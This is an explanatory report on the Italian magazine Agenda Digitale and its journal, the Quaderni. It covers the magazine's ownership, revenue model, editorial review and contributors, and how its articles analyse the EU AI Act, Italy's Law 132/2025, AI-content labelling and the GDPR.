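# Agenda Digitale: the Italian digital-policy magazine and its analysis of AI regulation

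## What Agenda Digitale is, who publishes it and who reads it

Agenda Digitale is an Italian online magazine about digital policy, free to read at agendadigitale.eu. Academics, lawyers, public officials and company specialists write for it on subjects including artificial intelligence, data protection, cybersecurity and the digitisation of public offices. It developed as one of the technology titles of Digital360, a Milan-based group that also sells marketing and consultancy. It publishes an open-access journal, the Quaderni di Agendadigitale.eu, three times a year. The journalist Alessandro Longo has edited the magazine since 2012.

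The magazine Agenda Digitale shares its name with public programmes and a research group. In Italian, "agenda digitale" is the ordinary term for the national and European programmes that pay for things like broadband, online public services and digital skills. A press release from around 2019 uses the term in this sense, reporting that Europe was making €1.65 billion a year available for the "Agenda Digitale" until 2020 and that Italy had used only 16% of it. The press release came from the Osservatorio Agenda Digitale, a research group at the business school of the Politecnico di Milano. The magazine is a private publication, separate from the programmes and the research group, and nothing in it counts as an official position. It does advocate digital change, however, and treats the need for it as settled. The front matter of the December 2025 Quaderni gives the journal's purpose as accompanying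 Italy's steps "towards the necessary digital revolution" (Agendadigitale.eu, 2025).

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Italy has also passed a national AI law, Law 132/2025. The GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, governs what organisations may do with personal data, and the Garante enforces it in Italy. The national authorities for AI are AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy, and ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency. AgID sits under the Prime Minister's office and also deals with digital identity, open data and innovative public procurement. Agcom is the communications regulator and keeps the national register of communications operators.

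### The masthead and the editor

The magazine is legally a newspaper. It has number 1927 in the press register of the Milan court, number 16446 in Agcom's register, and an ISSN, the international serial number for periodicals. Italian press law requires a periodical to register with the local court and to have a *direttore responsabile*, an editor legally responsible for what it publishes. Longo holds that position at Agenda Digitale. The court checks that the paperwork is in order but does not assess quality. The registration therefore supports the "journalistic" part of Agendadigitale.eu's description of itself as a "scientific and journalistic" title registered in Milan, but not the "scientific" part.

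Longo is a working reporter as well as an editor. According to the International Journalism Festival's *Alessandro Longo*, an undated speaker biography, he has written about digital subjects for national papers since 2003 and has long contributed weekly to Il Sole 24 Ore and la Repubblica. Since 2018 he has also edited Cybersecurity360, another Digital360 title, and he wrote a textbook on artificial intelligence that several universities have adopted. The biography describes Agenda Digitale as the reference magazine for Italy's digital agenda, but speakers often supply such descriptions themselves, so this is not evidence of the magazine's standing.

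### Digital360

Professors at the Politecnico di Milano founded Digital360 in 2012, the year Longo became editor. The fullest recent account of the group is its own sustainability report, *Rapporto di Sostenibilità biennio 2024-2025 e Relazione di Impatto 2025*, which the board approved on 22 May 2026. The report presents the company favourably, but its figures are concrete enough to be useful. At the end of 2025 the group had 1,248 staff and collaborators in Italy, Portugal and six Spanish-speaking countries. The group reports consolidated revenue of €140 million and more than 1,600 clients.

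Digital360 grew largely by buying other firms, including fifteen in 2022. It listed its shares in Milan in 2017 and left the stock exchange in autumn 2023, when the fund Three Hills Capital Partners invested in the company. D360 Holding now owns all of Digital360 S.p.A.

The group sells its services through three units. Digital360 Advisory advises companies on reorganisation, cybersecurity, AI adoption and legal compliance, and carried out more than 2,400 projects in Italy in 2024 and 2025. In one of its showcase projects, the group helped the energy engineering company Saipem bring Microsoft's AI assistant, 365 Copilot, to 15,000 employees after a pilot with 150. Digital360 GOV does comparable work for ministries, local authorities and the health sector, and includes the company that runs Forum PA, a yearly gathering of public administrators and their suppliers. Digital360 Connect does marketing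 for technology companies through campaigns, events, press relations and demand generation, which means finding likely buyers for a product and getting them interested.

The magazines are no longer in any of these units. Network Digital360, the publishing company, belonged to the group until 2024. Digital360 now holds only 25% of the company, and it is unclear who owns the rest.

This leaves some doubt about who publishes Agenda Digitale today. The masthead of the December 2025 Quaderni still lists Digital360 as publisher, although the publishing company was part of the group only until 2024. The masthead may be out of date. The table of contents a few pages later contains an uncorrected word-processor error message, which suggests that nobody checked the front matter closely. The footer of *Industry 4.0 360 Summit 2025* (2025), a page from the sister sustainability title ESG360, belongs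 to Nextwork360, which describes itself as Italy's largest network of business titles on digital transformation. Innovación Digital 360 (2025), a Latin American title, also describes itself as part of Nextwork360. Nextwork360's description is so close to the one Digital360 used for its own network that a change of name looks likely, though neither company's text confirms it. The older NetworkDigital360 logo was still at the top of the telecoms title CorCom in November 2026, above Salerno (2026), *NeoConnessi contro il cyberbullismo, 542 progetti in gara*, a news item about a school competition. Calling Agenda Digitale "a Digital360 title" is therefore right about its origins and commercial surroundings, but may be wrong about who controls it.

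The number of titles is uncertain too. When Digital360 launched Cybersecurity360 in 2018, it counted more than 40, but that total included online and print publications, websites and newsletters. No newer count seems to be available. In its latest report, the group stopped giving the number of articles published, saying that the publishing company is now outside its accounts.

### How a free magazine earns money

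These titles are free to read and earn their money from companies that want to reach their readers. Someone who searches the web for information about a new regulation or a security product may land on an article, and its topic gives a fair idea of that person's job and what they may need to buy.

Digital360 then sells access to such people. In its 2018 announcement it presented Cybersecurity360, "like the group's other titles", as a platform for communication services, white papers, research reports, webinars, lead generation, round tables and conferences. A white paper in this trade is a free downloadable guide, often on a theme that suits a sponsor. Lead generation means collecting potential customers' details for a seller to follow up, for example by asking readers for their name, employer and email address in exchange for a white paper. CorCom groups its white papers, events and webinars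 in a "premium area". In its brochure, Innovación Digital 360 promises brand recognition and demand generation to the technology companies that pay for these services.

Events work in much the same way, whether in person or online. Forum PA had 147 partners in 2025, and Digital360 Connect organises fairs, conventions and webinars for clients.

Digital360 differs from an ordinary trade publisher because it has had its own services to sell to readers, so a reader could become a client of its consultants as well as a contact for a sponsor. In its impact report for 2022, Digital360 (2023) described two businesses that shared the network of titles as an asset, one helping technology companies find customers and the other advising companies and public bodies. On an undated page of its website, the group said the network was the basis of its marketing services and allowed both businesses to identify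 new prospects continuously and reach small and medium-sized firms.

The group's editorial and consulting sides could work closely together, as they did at Cybersecurity360. When that title launched in 2018, its scientific head was Alessio Pennasilico of P4I, the group's consultancy, and P4I's experts also wrote the column that answered readers' questions. Agenda Digitale may not have worked the same way. The descriptions of the business cover the network as a whole, and there appear to be no public accounts showing how much Agenda Digitale itself earns from sponsors or leads.

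Still, the incentive matters for anyone who reads the magazine on regulation. Digital360 Advisory sells legal compliance services and help with adopting AI. An article explaining that a new law calls for risk assessments, staff training and new documentation also describes work that consultants charge for, whatever its author intended. The article may be entirely accurate, and any commercial pressure is more likely to affect which topics get space and how urgent they sound than whether the law is quoted correctly. The sale of most of the publishing company has presumably weakened the connection, but Digital360 still lists communication through the editorial network among the ways it deals with clients and suppliers, and it counts Network Digital360's articles towards its own work in spreading digital knowledge.

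### Who reads it

In a press kit, the publisher, Digital360 (2023), described its network as a point of reference for managers, professionals, policy makers, politicians, technology companies, start-ups and public administrations, "with millions of visitors per month". In a 2024 release about its new board, it claimed to have the largest community of managers, entrepreneurs and professionals around its portals.

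These are sales claims from a company that sold access to those people, and they cover the whole network. The monthly figure adds up dozens of titles, may count the same person several times, and includes visitors who arrived from a search engine and left after a paragraph. Neither the publisher nor an independent measurement body appears to have published an audience figure for Agenda Digitale alone, so it is unclear whether it has thousands of readers or hundreds of thousands.

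The evidence about who reads Agenda Digitale is indirect, and it is strongest for academics and officials of the regulators. The referees of the Quaderni include one person from the Garante, five from Agcom and many university staff, and the University of Palermo's research repository holds a copy of the December 2025 issue. Referees and authors are not a representative sample of readers, but people who lend their names to a publication usually look at it. The evidence is thinner for lawyers and data protection officers (the staff or outside advisers who oversee an organisation's compliance with the GDPR). The Quaderni have a separate section on digital law, which would make little sense without readers who care about the subject. The business model depends on reaching company managers, which suggests that the publisher pursues them but does not prove that they read the magazine.

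The group reaches civil servants through channels other than the magazine. Forum PA has more than 27,000 registered members, and the group's online school for public employees had 91,529 participants. Neither figure measures the magazine's readership.

Signs of use by outsiders would be stronger evidence, but each needs checking. For example, the website of Italy's national council of engineers has a press clipping about the entry into force of Law 132/2025, *Entra in vigore la legge 132/2025* (Sandonnini, 2025). The article comes from AI4Business, a different title that Sandonnini runs as a senior web editor at Digital360, so it doesn't show that the council follows Agenda Digitale. A simpler explanation than regular reading is that a clipping service found the article, because Sandonnini quotes a circular in which the council reminds its members of their duties when they use AI, and organisations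 commonly pay such services to find articles that mention them.

A citation in an Italian parliamentary research dossier would be stronger evidence of the journal's influence than one in the Quaderni, since the staff who prepare the dossiers choose sources for their own use. Agendadigitale.eu asks contributors to take account of articles the journal has already published and to cite them where relevant, so the number of citations in the Quaderni would partly reflect that policy.

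## Who writes for it and how articles are chosen and reviewed

Agendadigitale.eu prints a few rules for authors at the front of the Quaderni, including a request that they cite the journal's earlier articles. Prospective authors first write to the magazine's general email address to agree on a subject and an exact length, then send an abstract of about 500 characters (some 75 words). The finished text should be between 6,000 and 20,000 characters (roughly 900 to 3,000 words) unless the two sides agree on more. References follow the sixth edition of APA style, the American Psychological Association's author-date system.

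This order is closer to journalism than to academic publishing. An academic journal usually receives a finished manuscript and then decides whether to accept it. At the Quaderni, the editors choose the author and agree on the subject with them before the article is written. A referee may still ask for changes later.

The editors apply the rules loosely. A full page of the December 2025 issue holds about 4,000 characters, so the upper limit is five or six pages, yet at least twelve of its 21 articles are nine pages or longer. In the August 2025 issue from Agendadigitale.eu, Vincenzo Ambriola and Caterina Flick's article on legal personality for AI has numbered references, which APA style does not allow. The rules are also the same as in the issue Agendadigitale.eu published in mid-2019, although the APA released a seventh edition of its style manual later that year.

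Each issue lists a *comitato di referaggio*, a panel of referees, coordinated by Luca Gastaldi of the Politecnico di Milano. But the front matter does not describe the review procedure in 2019, in the mid-2024 issue from Agendadigitale.eu or in the two later issues of 2025. It is therefore unclear whether every article goes to a referee, how many people read it, whether they know the author's name or how often they reject an article.

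One article in the December 2025 issue offers a rough test of the magazine's review process. Riccardo Manzotti, a professor of philosophy at IULM university in Milan, argues that computer scientists have no good technical grounds for denying that large language models think. His article misdescribes the formula for attention, the calculation these models use to relate the words of a text to one another. The model computes the formula's three matrices, Q, K and V, from the text it is processing, using weights learned in training. Manzotti instead describes V as a passage of training text, and Q and K as matrices that training adjusts until they can regenerate it. The error does little damage to his argument, which is mostly philosophical, but a referee who works on machine learning would probably have caught it. The panel includes at least two AI specialists, Antonio Chella and Guido Vetere,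 so either no such specialist read the article or the review left the error in place.

### The daily site

Even less is public about how the daily site chooses and checks its articles. The referees belong to the journal, and there is no sign that they also review the site's articles, so it is safest to assume that only an editor has checked them.

The newsroom has been small. In 2019 the masthead had two web editors under Longo, Alessandra Talarico and Nicoletta Pisanu, and later issues do not list newsroom staff. Digital360's *Junior web editor*, an undated job advertisement, lists the duties as writing news and articles from various sources, optimising them for search engines, revising and uploading texts and images, and tracking each piece's traffic. Candidates needed a background in communication or journalism, an interest in digital innovation and a basic knowledge of tools such as ChatGPT.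 The advertisement covers all the group's titles, so Agenda Digitale may have asked for more. An editor with this training can fix a confusing paragraph or a misleading headline but could easily miss a wrong reading of the AI Act, so accuracy on points of law depends mostly on the author.

The site's newsroom probably also edits the Quaderni articles, which have short standfirsts, phrases in bold, frequent subheadings and headlines phrased as questions, such as "L'IA ci rende stupidi?" ("Is AI making us stupid?"). A 2019 article by Bruno Mastroianni of the University of Florence has a standfirst that ends "Vediamo come" ("Let's see how") and a link to an earlier piece on the site. Some texts may appear both in the Quaderni and on the site.

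### The masthead

Longo is the responsible editor of both the magazine and the journal. The journal also has two scientific directors: Paolo Ferri, who teaches educational technology at Milano-Bicocca, and Mario Morcellini, an emeritus professor of the sociology of communication at Sapienza in Rome. Both were already on the masthead in 2019, as executive editors.

Until August 2025 the journal had a scientific committee of 45 members, chaired by Alessandro Perego of the Politecnico di Milano and including specialists in AI, law and computer ethics. In December a committee of 33 replaced it, under the heading "Area XIV", the official category for political and social sciences. Only eleven people sat on both. Most of the new members are academics, but they include a pollster and a television presenter who also teaches science communication. There is no equivalent committee for law, although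 the December issue has a law section, which the August issue lacked.

The panel of referees has changed much less. It has 48 members, including 30 of the 32 who were on it in 2019. Many entries still have their 2019 wording, so some details may be out of date. The December 2025 issue lists Antonio Rafele at Sapienza among the committee members but at Unicusano, an online university, among the referees.

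Eight of the referees work at the Politecnico di Milano, whose professors founded Digital360, and two work at private law firms. The referees also include officials from Agcom and the Garante. Thirteen referees also sit on the scientific committee, so some of the people who oversee the journal's standards also apply them to individual articles.

### Whether Anvur recognises the journal

Anvur, the agency that evaluates Italian universities, keeps a list of recognised journals for each disciplinary area, with two grades, "scientific" and the more selective "class A". The lists matter for the Abilitazione Scientifica Nazionale (ASN), the national qualification that academics have needed to compete for a professorship. In fields such as sociology and law, candidates have had to reach minimum numbers of publications, and journal articles have counted only if Anvur recognised the journal.

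Under Anvur's *Regolamento per la classificazione delle riviste* (2019), a journal's editor or publisher can apply for recognition, and a working group for the relevant area then proposes a classification. Under the procedure in place at the time of Anvur's *Documento di Accompagnamento* (2015), the agency's governing council then approved a reasoned judgement, which took effect in the next round of the ASN.

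The Quaderni may not have this recognition. Anvur's *Elenco delle riviste scientifiche dell'Area 14* (2021), its October 2021 list for the political and social sciences, has no matching entry under "Agenda", "Quaderni" or "I Quaderni". The journal was less than three years old at the time and may have been added to the Area 14 list since. Anvur has continued to update its lists, and in March 2026 it published the *Elenco delle riviste scientifiche dell'Area 10* (2026), which covers subjects including literature and art history.

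The new committee's heading may be a sign of this, since a journal has little reason to organise its committee by official area unless it has or wants recognition in that area. But recognised journals usually advertise the fact, and the December 2025 front matter does not mention Anvur. The journal may be preparing an application, which would explain both, but this is a guess. It has at least kept to its timetable. Number 2 covered May to August 2019 and number 23, which Agendadigitale.eu published in 2026, covers May to August of that year, an average of exactly three issues a year. Readers can check whether the journal is recognised by looking for its ISSN, 2421-4167, in Anvur's current list for Area 14.

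A listing would be limited evidence of quality. In a 2013 note, Anvur warned that its lists were not exhaustive and could omit prestigious journals in which no Italian academic or candidate had published. The lists are also inclusive, and the one for Area 14 in 2021 contains the design magazine Abitare and the Journal of Crystal Growth.

Anvur classifies journals separately for each area, so recognition of the Quaderni in Area 14 would help a sociologist but not necessarily a constitutional lawyer, whose subject belongs to Area 12. If the journal is not listed in their area, doctoral students in law who publish in it gain readers and a line on their CV, but their articles do not add to the ASN's publication counts.

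### Who wrote the two issues of late 2025

The table groups the articles in the August and December 2025 issues by subject (judged from their titles) and by how the contents pages describe their authors. An article with two authors counts once.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | | |
| AI and automation, outside the law section | 4 | 10 |
| Media, online behaviour and society | 3 | 4 |
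| Education and historical research | 3 | 0 |
| Law section | 0 | 7 |
| **Authors** | | |
| University staff and doctoral researchers | 7 | 19 |
| Company manager | 0 | 2 |
| Retired professor with a foundation's legal director | 1 | 0 |
| Other professionals, no employer given | 2 | 0 |
| **Total articles** | **10** | **21** |

The December issue is twice as long, more academic and more concerned with AI. Two of the law articles also have AI in their titles, bringing the total on the subject to twelve of 21.

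Six of the seven law articles come from Roma Tre University, five of them from its law department: a full professor, an associate professor, a research fellow and two doctoral students. The seventh author teaches at eCampus, an online university. Having so many authors from one department suggests that a single research group supplied most of the section, perhaps at the journal's invitation. The articles may be no worse for this, but they are not a cross-section of Italian legal opinion.

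The rest of the journal also has regular contributors. Marino D'Amore of Unicusano wrote for both issues. Francesca Rizzuto of the University of Palermo wrote one article and co-wrote another in December, after co-writing one in mid-2024. Ambriola, Giuseppe Galetta and Giacomo Buoncompagni appeared in both the mid-2024 and August 2025 issues.

### What the authors know and what they stand to gain

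The main advantage of such authors is their first-hand knowledge of the subject. Flick, for example, was legal director of AgID before she moved to the technology foundation Enea Tech e Biomedical. Someone who has advised a public agency on the law knows which provisions cause trouble in practice, which a general reporter would need time to learn. Experts can also write quickly about a new law because they have often followed it since the first draft. Speed matters more on the daily site than in a journal that comes out every four months.

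The same closeness creates conflicts of interest. Lawyers and consultants who sell compliance advice, like Digital360's own consultants, have an incentive to make a law sound urgent. No author in the two issues lists a law firm or consultancy as an employer, so the concern applies more to the daily site, where practising lawyers write regularly. But academics may still have private clients, since Italian rules allow professors on part-time contracts to practise as lawyers.

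Officials who write for the magazine may hesitate to criticise their own agency, and readers may mistake their opinions for its policy. Teresa Balduzzi, one of the Roma Tre doctoral students, is also an expert at ACN, and her December article is about the GDPR in the age of big data and AI. Her conflict of interest is mild because the Garante, not ACN, enforces the GDPR, so her subject overlaps with ACN's work mainly on AI.

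The two articles by a company manager are both by Andrea Laudadio, who heads TIM Academy & Development, the training arm of the telecoms company TIM. They cover heavy users of generative AI and the skills people need to work with it. His job gives him useful experience of both subjects, but also a professional interest in concluding that staff need more training.

Referees can have conflicts as well. Four members of the panel list privacy among their subjects: Giuseppe D'Acquisto of the Garante, Davide Mula of Agcom, Francesco Capparelli of the law firm ICT Legal Consulting, and Franco Pizzetti of the University of Turin. Veronica Montozzi's December article covers the network of European data protection authorities and, according to its title, weaknesses in how they govern the GDPR. If the editors wanted a privacy specialist from the panel to review it, only Pizzetti was a professor, and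 the other three work for an authority or a law firm. A Garante official might know the most about the subject but also have the most reason to resist the article's criticisms.

The journal is fairly open about affiliations. Its contents pages list Balduzzi as working with ACN and Laudadio for TIM, but they omit some other affiliations. In August, a project manager and a journalist are listed without an employer, and a doctoral student without a university. In December, a full professor is also listed without a university. The entries do not cover clients, consultancy work or research funding, and the submission rules do not require authors to declare them.

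The printed rules also don't cover articles by the journal's own people. D'Amore was on the scientific committee when his December article appeared, and Luca Toschi was on the editorial committee when he co-wrote an article in 2024. Academic journals often publish their committee members, but careful journals state that someone else handled the review.

Under press law, the responsible editor, Longo, must belong to the professional register of journalists, whose code of conduct requires a clear separation between advertising and news. The code does not bind the professors, lawyers and managers who contribute but are not journalists.

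## How it analyses the EU AI Act and Italy's AI law

Two articles in the Quaderni from Agendadigitale.eu deal with the AI Act at length. In the August 2025 issue, Vincenzo Ambriola and Caterina Flick ask whether AI should have legal personality. In the mid-2026 issue, Samuele Minuti, a doctoral student at Unicusano, explains the Act's rules on disclosing AI-generated content. Neither article is mainly about Italy's AI law, and two articles are too few to establish a general position on AI regulation.

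The contents pages that Agendadigitale.eu published in December 2025, and those of the journal's other two issues, list no titles that name the AI Act, Law 132/2025 or the national AI strategy, though some articles may discuss them in passing. The journal has since given law more weight, and by mid-2026 it had a 16-member scientific committee for the subject.

### The timetable

The AI Act applies in stages, and the EU changed the timetable in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Ferrari (2026). It was approved on 29 June. Minuti says it took effect as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

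| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 10 October 2025 | Law 132/2025 |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act |
| 23 October 2026 | Legislative Decree 179/2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI output by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
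| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products |

The Italian law's date comes from its official text, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). The last two rows follow the distinction in BitMAT's *AI Act*, a trade-press guide to what the Omnibus postponed.

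### AI as a product

Legal personality is the capacity, which people and companies have, to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Ambriola and Flick describe two ways of deciding whether AI should have it too. The more common one compares machines with people and looks for abilities such as solving problems, feeling empathy or reacting to the unexpected. The other, which EU law follows, treats an AI system as a product, whatever its abilities.

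A product can be sold in the EU only if it meets technical rules designed to prevent harm, and the businesses that make it, sell it or use it in their own services are responsible for meeting those rules. The AI Act follows this pattern by giving companies legal duties that depend on their role, while the AI system itself has none. But Ambriola and Flick believe generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have become autonomous enough to reopen the debate over whether AI systems should have duties of their own.

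Their own history of the debate includes the main objection to legal personality for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament was open to legal personality for robots, but the Commission's expert group on AI later rejected it because it might let companies escape liability. A court can seize a company's assets, but an AI agent has only the assets somebody gives it. Greater autonomy does not remove this problem. The law could instead make the developer or user pay for damage an autonomous system causes, much as Italian law does with the owners of animals.

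Their account of the Act is sound, though two historical details are imprecise. They date the expert group's rejection of legal personality to a 2018 report and link to the group's definition of AI, but the rejection appeared in its policy recommendations of June 2019. They also write that the arrival of generative AI in 2022 forced the Commission to add rules on systemic risk, but Parliament and the Council added those rules while negotiating over the Commission's 2021 proposal.

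Lawmakers have since kept the product model. In 2025 the Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software including AI, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Italy made a similar choice in copyright, where Law 132/2025 protects a work made with AI only if it results from a human author's intellectual effort.

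### Labelling AI content

Minuti's article is closer to what a company or public office needs. Article 50 of the AI Act contains four duties, and he assigns each to the right party:

- Providers of systems that talk to people must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
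- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Minuti also makes clear that the rules on chatbots and deepfakes were still due to apply in August 2026, even though the EU was said to have "postponed the AI Act". The Omnibus left Article 50 largely unchanged. Its only extension there gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, and that deadline has now passed.

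Minuti mainly argues that a label is not enough. The Act requires the information to be clear and to reach people no later than their first contact with the system or content, so a line in the terms of use is insufficient. Marks can also fail, because detection tools work with probabilities and lose accuracy when someone compresses a file or uploads it again. Minuti therefore recommends that organisations list their uses of AI, work out their role in each one, review outputs and keep records. He says that this programme is his own reconstruction and that the Act does not spell it out. He does not estimate what it would cost a small company.

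Minuti is less careful about the exemption for publishers. A publisher need not disclose AI-generated text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility. The law firm Ughi e Nunziante (2026) describes the exemption in the same terms in a note for the trade-press association ANES. Minuti adds that the review must be substantial, with checks on sources and accuracy and a record of what the editor did. His reading is sensible, since a glance before publication would otherwise be enough, but he presents it as a requirement when the Act's wording is looser. The exemption matters to Agenda Digitale if its web editors use tools such as ChatGPT.

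Minuti also leaves out an exemption relevant to his fear that labels will lose their meaning if every digital touch-up needs one. Article 50 exempts systems from the marking duty when they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the material. This removes many trivial cases from the duty, but it does not settle when an edited video becomes a deepfake.

The article never mentions Law 132/2025, which is a more serious gap for an Italian reader. That law made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-altered images, video or voices of them without their consent. A company that followed Minuti's advice on labels could still be unaware of the most severe penalty for a deepfake. He also doesn't discuss the AI Act's fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 50. Ughi e Nunziante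 say the penalty system fully applies from 2 August 2026.

The editing is uneven. A paragraph about the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content appears twice in a row, and the first version misspells the code's title. The footnote for a claim about "recent studies" of deepfake moderation cites 55 pages of a 2024 book on creating and communicating with generative AI. These faults suggest that nobody read the final proofs closely, but they do not affect the account of the four duties.

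### Whether the national law adds anything

Italian lawyers disagree about how much Law 132/2025 changes. In a summary for its members, *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, the Sondrio bar association cites Article 3(5) as showing that the law introduces no obligations beyond the European ones.

The clause is narrower than this summary suggests. It rules out new duties *for AI systems and general-purpose models* beyond those in the AI Act. Italy cannot, say, add an extra technical test for software, so a software company may find little in the law that changes its product. Other articles regulate the people who use AI. Professionals such as architects and accountants must tell clients in plain language which AI systems they use, a duty the AI Act does not contain. The deepfake offence is also new.

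AgID's web page *Artificial Intelligence* presents the law as a comprehensive framework for fields including health, employment, justice and education. That description is generous, because many of the provisions state principles or instruct the government to write further rules. Their practical value depends on decrees such as 179/2026.

The current national AI strategy covers 2024 to 2026, and Law 132/2025 requires the government to approve a strategy at least every two years. No successor seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Articles that treat the current strategy as government policy will soon need checking against its replacement.

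### Whether AgID and ACN are independent enough

AgID and ACN, the authorities named in Law 132/2025, both answer to the Prime Minister's office, while the Garante is independent of the government. The practical argument for choosing the two agencies is that they already deal with public software and cybersecurity. But public bodies also use AI, so a government agency may have to investigate a ministry.

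In an opinion of 5 November 2024, before the law passed, the European Commission reminded Italy that its AI authorities must have the independence set out in Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU law on police use of personal data. The Italian digital-rights group Hermes Center (2025) learned of the opinion from a Senate committee's records and used it to renew its call for debate.

The objection is strongest for policing, border control and the courts, where the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be supervised by a data protection authority or a body meeting the same conditions. For other systems, such as a private employer's hiring software, the Act requires authorities to act independently and impartially but does not say they must be outside government. AgID could therefore be an acceptable supervisor for a bank's chatbot but a doubtful one for police facial recognition.

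Independence also depends on money. The AI Act requires each country to give its authorities adequate staff and funds. But in a technical report on its draft decree, the Italian government (2026) wrote that the authorities would do their work with existing resources. In what appears to be the version it sent to the Senate in July 2026, it gave AgID and ACN powers to supervise, inspect and impose penalties. If the final decree kept both these powers and the limit on funding, the agencies have a large new job and no extra budget, which could weaken enforcement even if no minister interferes.

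Minuti does not name either authority, so someone who wanted to report an undisclosed deepfake would not learn from his article where to go.

### Whether delay helps companies

The European Commission (2025) argued for postponement because countries had been slow to name authorities and the bodies that assess products, and because the harmonised standards were not ready. These standards are technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it complies with the law. The Commission argued that without them, compliance would cost companies and public bodies much more and innovation would slow. A company that designed its own tests in 2026 might have had to repeat them once the standards arrived.

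Ferrari warned before the final vote that simplifying the rules does not suspend the duty to comply with them. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026), writing after the Omnibus took effect, also advised organisations to keep listing and classifying their AI systems without delay. This advice is sound, because a company does not need a technical standard to find out which AI systems it uses and for what.

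The delay probably helps providers more than deployers. A provider has to document and test its system, and relies heavily on the standards to do so. A deployer mostly has to follow instructions, keep records and appoint a competent person to oversee the system, and could have done much of this in 2026. The delay hurts job applicants and others whom these systems assess, since they wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

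### An employer that screens job applications

If an Italian manufacturer buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, the manufacturer is the deployer under the AI Act and the software company is the provider. The Act lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task can fall outside this category, but not if it profiles people. Software that scores candidates on their experience and skills does profile them, so it remains high-risk.

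An accurate article written before the Omnibus would have given 2 August 2026 as the compliance deadline, but by December 2026 most of the manufacturer's tasks had a different deadline.

| What the employer must do or check | Date before the Omnibus | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid tools that infer candidates' emotions | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Follow the provider's instructions, appoint a competent overseer and keep logs for at least six months | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
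| Tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to assess them | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Check that a recruitment chatbot identifies itself as AI (the provider's duty) | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Tell workers about fully automated systems used in hiring, under Italian employment law | Already in force | In force |

The GDPR's limits on automated decisions also apply now. Minuti cites the *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could cover a candidate's score when the recruiter almost always follows it. The postponement therefore doesn't allow the manufacturer to let the software decide alone.

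The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, and the sections that Tuffarelli and La Porta list as postponed do not include this right. But it depends on the high-risk classification, which is postponed, so a rejected candidate probably cannot use it until December 2027. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A tool bought in 2026 and never significantly redesigned might therefore stay outside those duties after the deadline.

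According to La Stampa's *AI Act cambia le regole*, AI "will no longer be able to decide alone" whom to hire, and the recruitment firm Hays Italia welcomes the rules. The classification of hiring tools as high-risk is correct, but employers also need to know when their duties start, which a headline can easily leave out.

The old advice was legally correct until the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. From November 2025 a careful author could have warned that a delay was possible, and from May 2026 that it was likely, but could not yet have given the new date as law. An article from the summer of 2025 could have become outdated within a year on when the employer had to comply, even if it described every duty correctly.

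Such changes are hard to spot in the Quaderni. Each issue has a month or period on its cover, but the articles by Minuti and by Ambriola and Flick are undated, and the printed rules for authors include no procedure for updates or corrections. Articles on the daily site are probably dated, since the telecoms company Unidata (2025) dated one to 10 July 2025 in its press review. It is unclear whether the editors add a note to older articles when the law changes.

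## How it analyses data protection and AI in public bodies

The law section of the December 2025 Quaderni from Agendadigitale.eu has seven articles, most of them about data protection or public bodies' use of technology. The section has its own masthead, with two directors from Roma Tre, Carlo Colapietro and Antonio Iannuzzi, and a scientific committee. The articles compare legal provisions and scholars' opinions but contain no original data. At least two of them were out of date on a point of law when the issue appeared.

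### Whether the GDPR still fits big data and AI

Teresa Balduzzi thinks the GDPR can still partly protect people now that organisations analyse huge data sets and use AI. The regulation relies on an identifiable controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to fix its purposes in advance. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose cannot reuse them for an incompatible one. For example, a town that holds addresses for waste collection could not normally feed them into a system that looks for benefit fraud. But with big data, many organisations often share data and find uses for them later.

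The GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly, but not anonymised data. Balduzzi doubts that true anonymity is still possible in many cases. Researchers have identified Netflix users from their film ratings, and in 2013 a group at MIT traced published genetic data back to the people who had supplied them. Under the regulation, data count as personal if identification is reasonably likely, given its cost and the available technology, so data that are anonymous today may become personal when better tools arrive.

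Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a residence permit. The ban does not apply if the person consents, a contract requires the decision or a law authorises it, and Balduzzi thinks these exceptions leave little of the ban in force. When an exception applies, the person can usually still ask for human review and contest the result. An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve every result, so the European data protection authorities' guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

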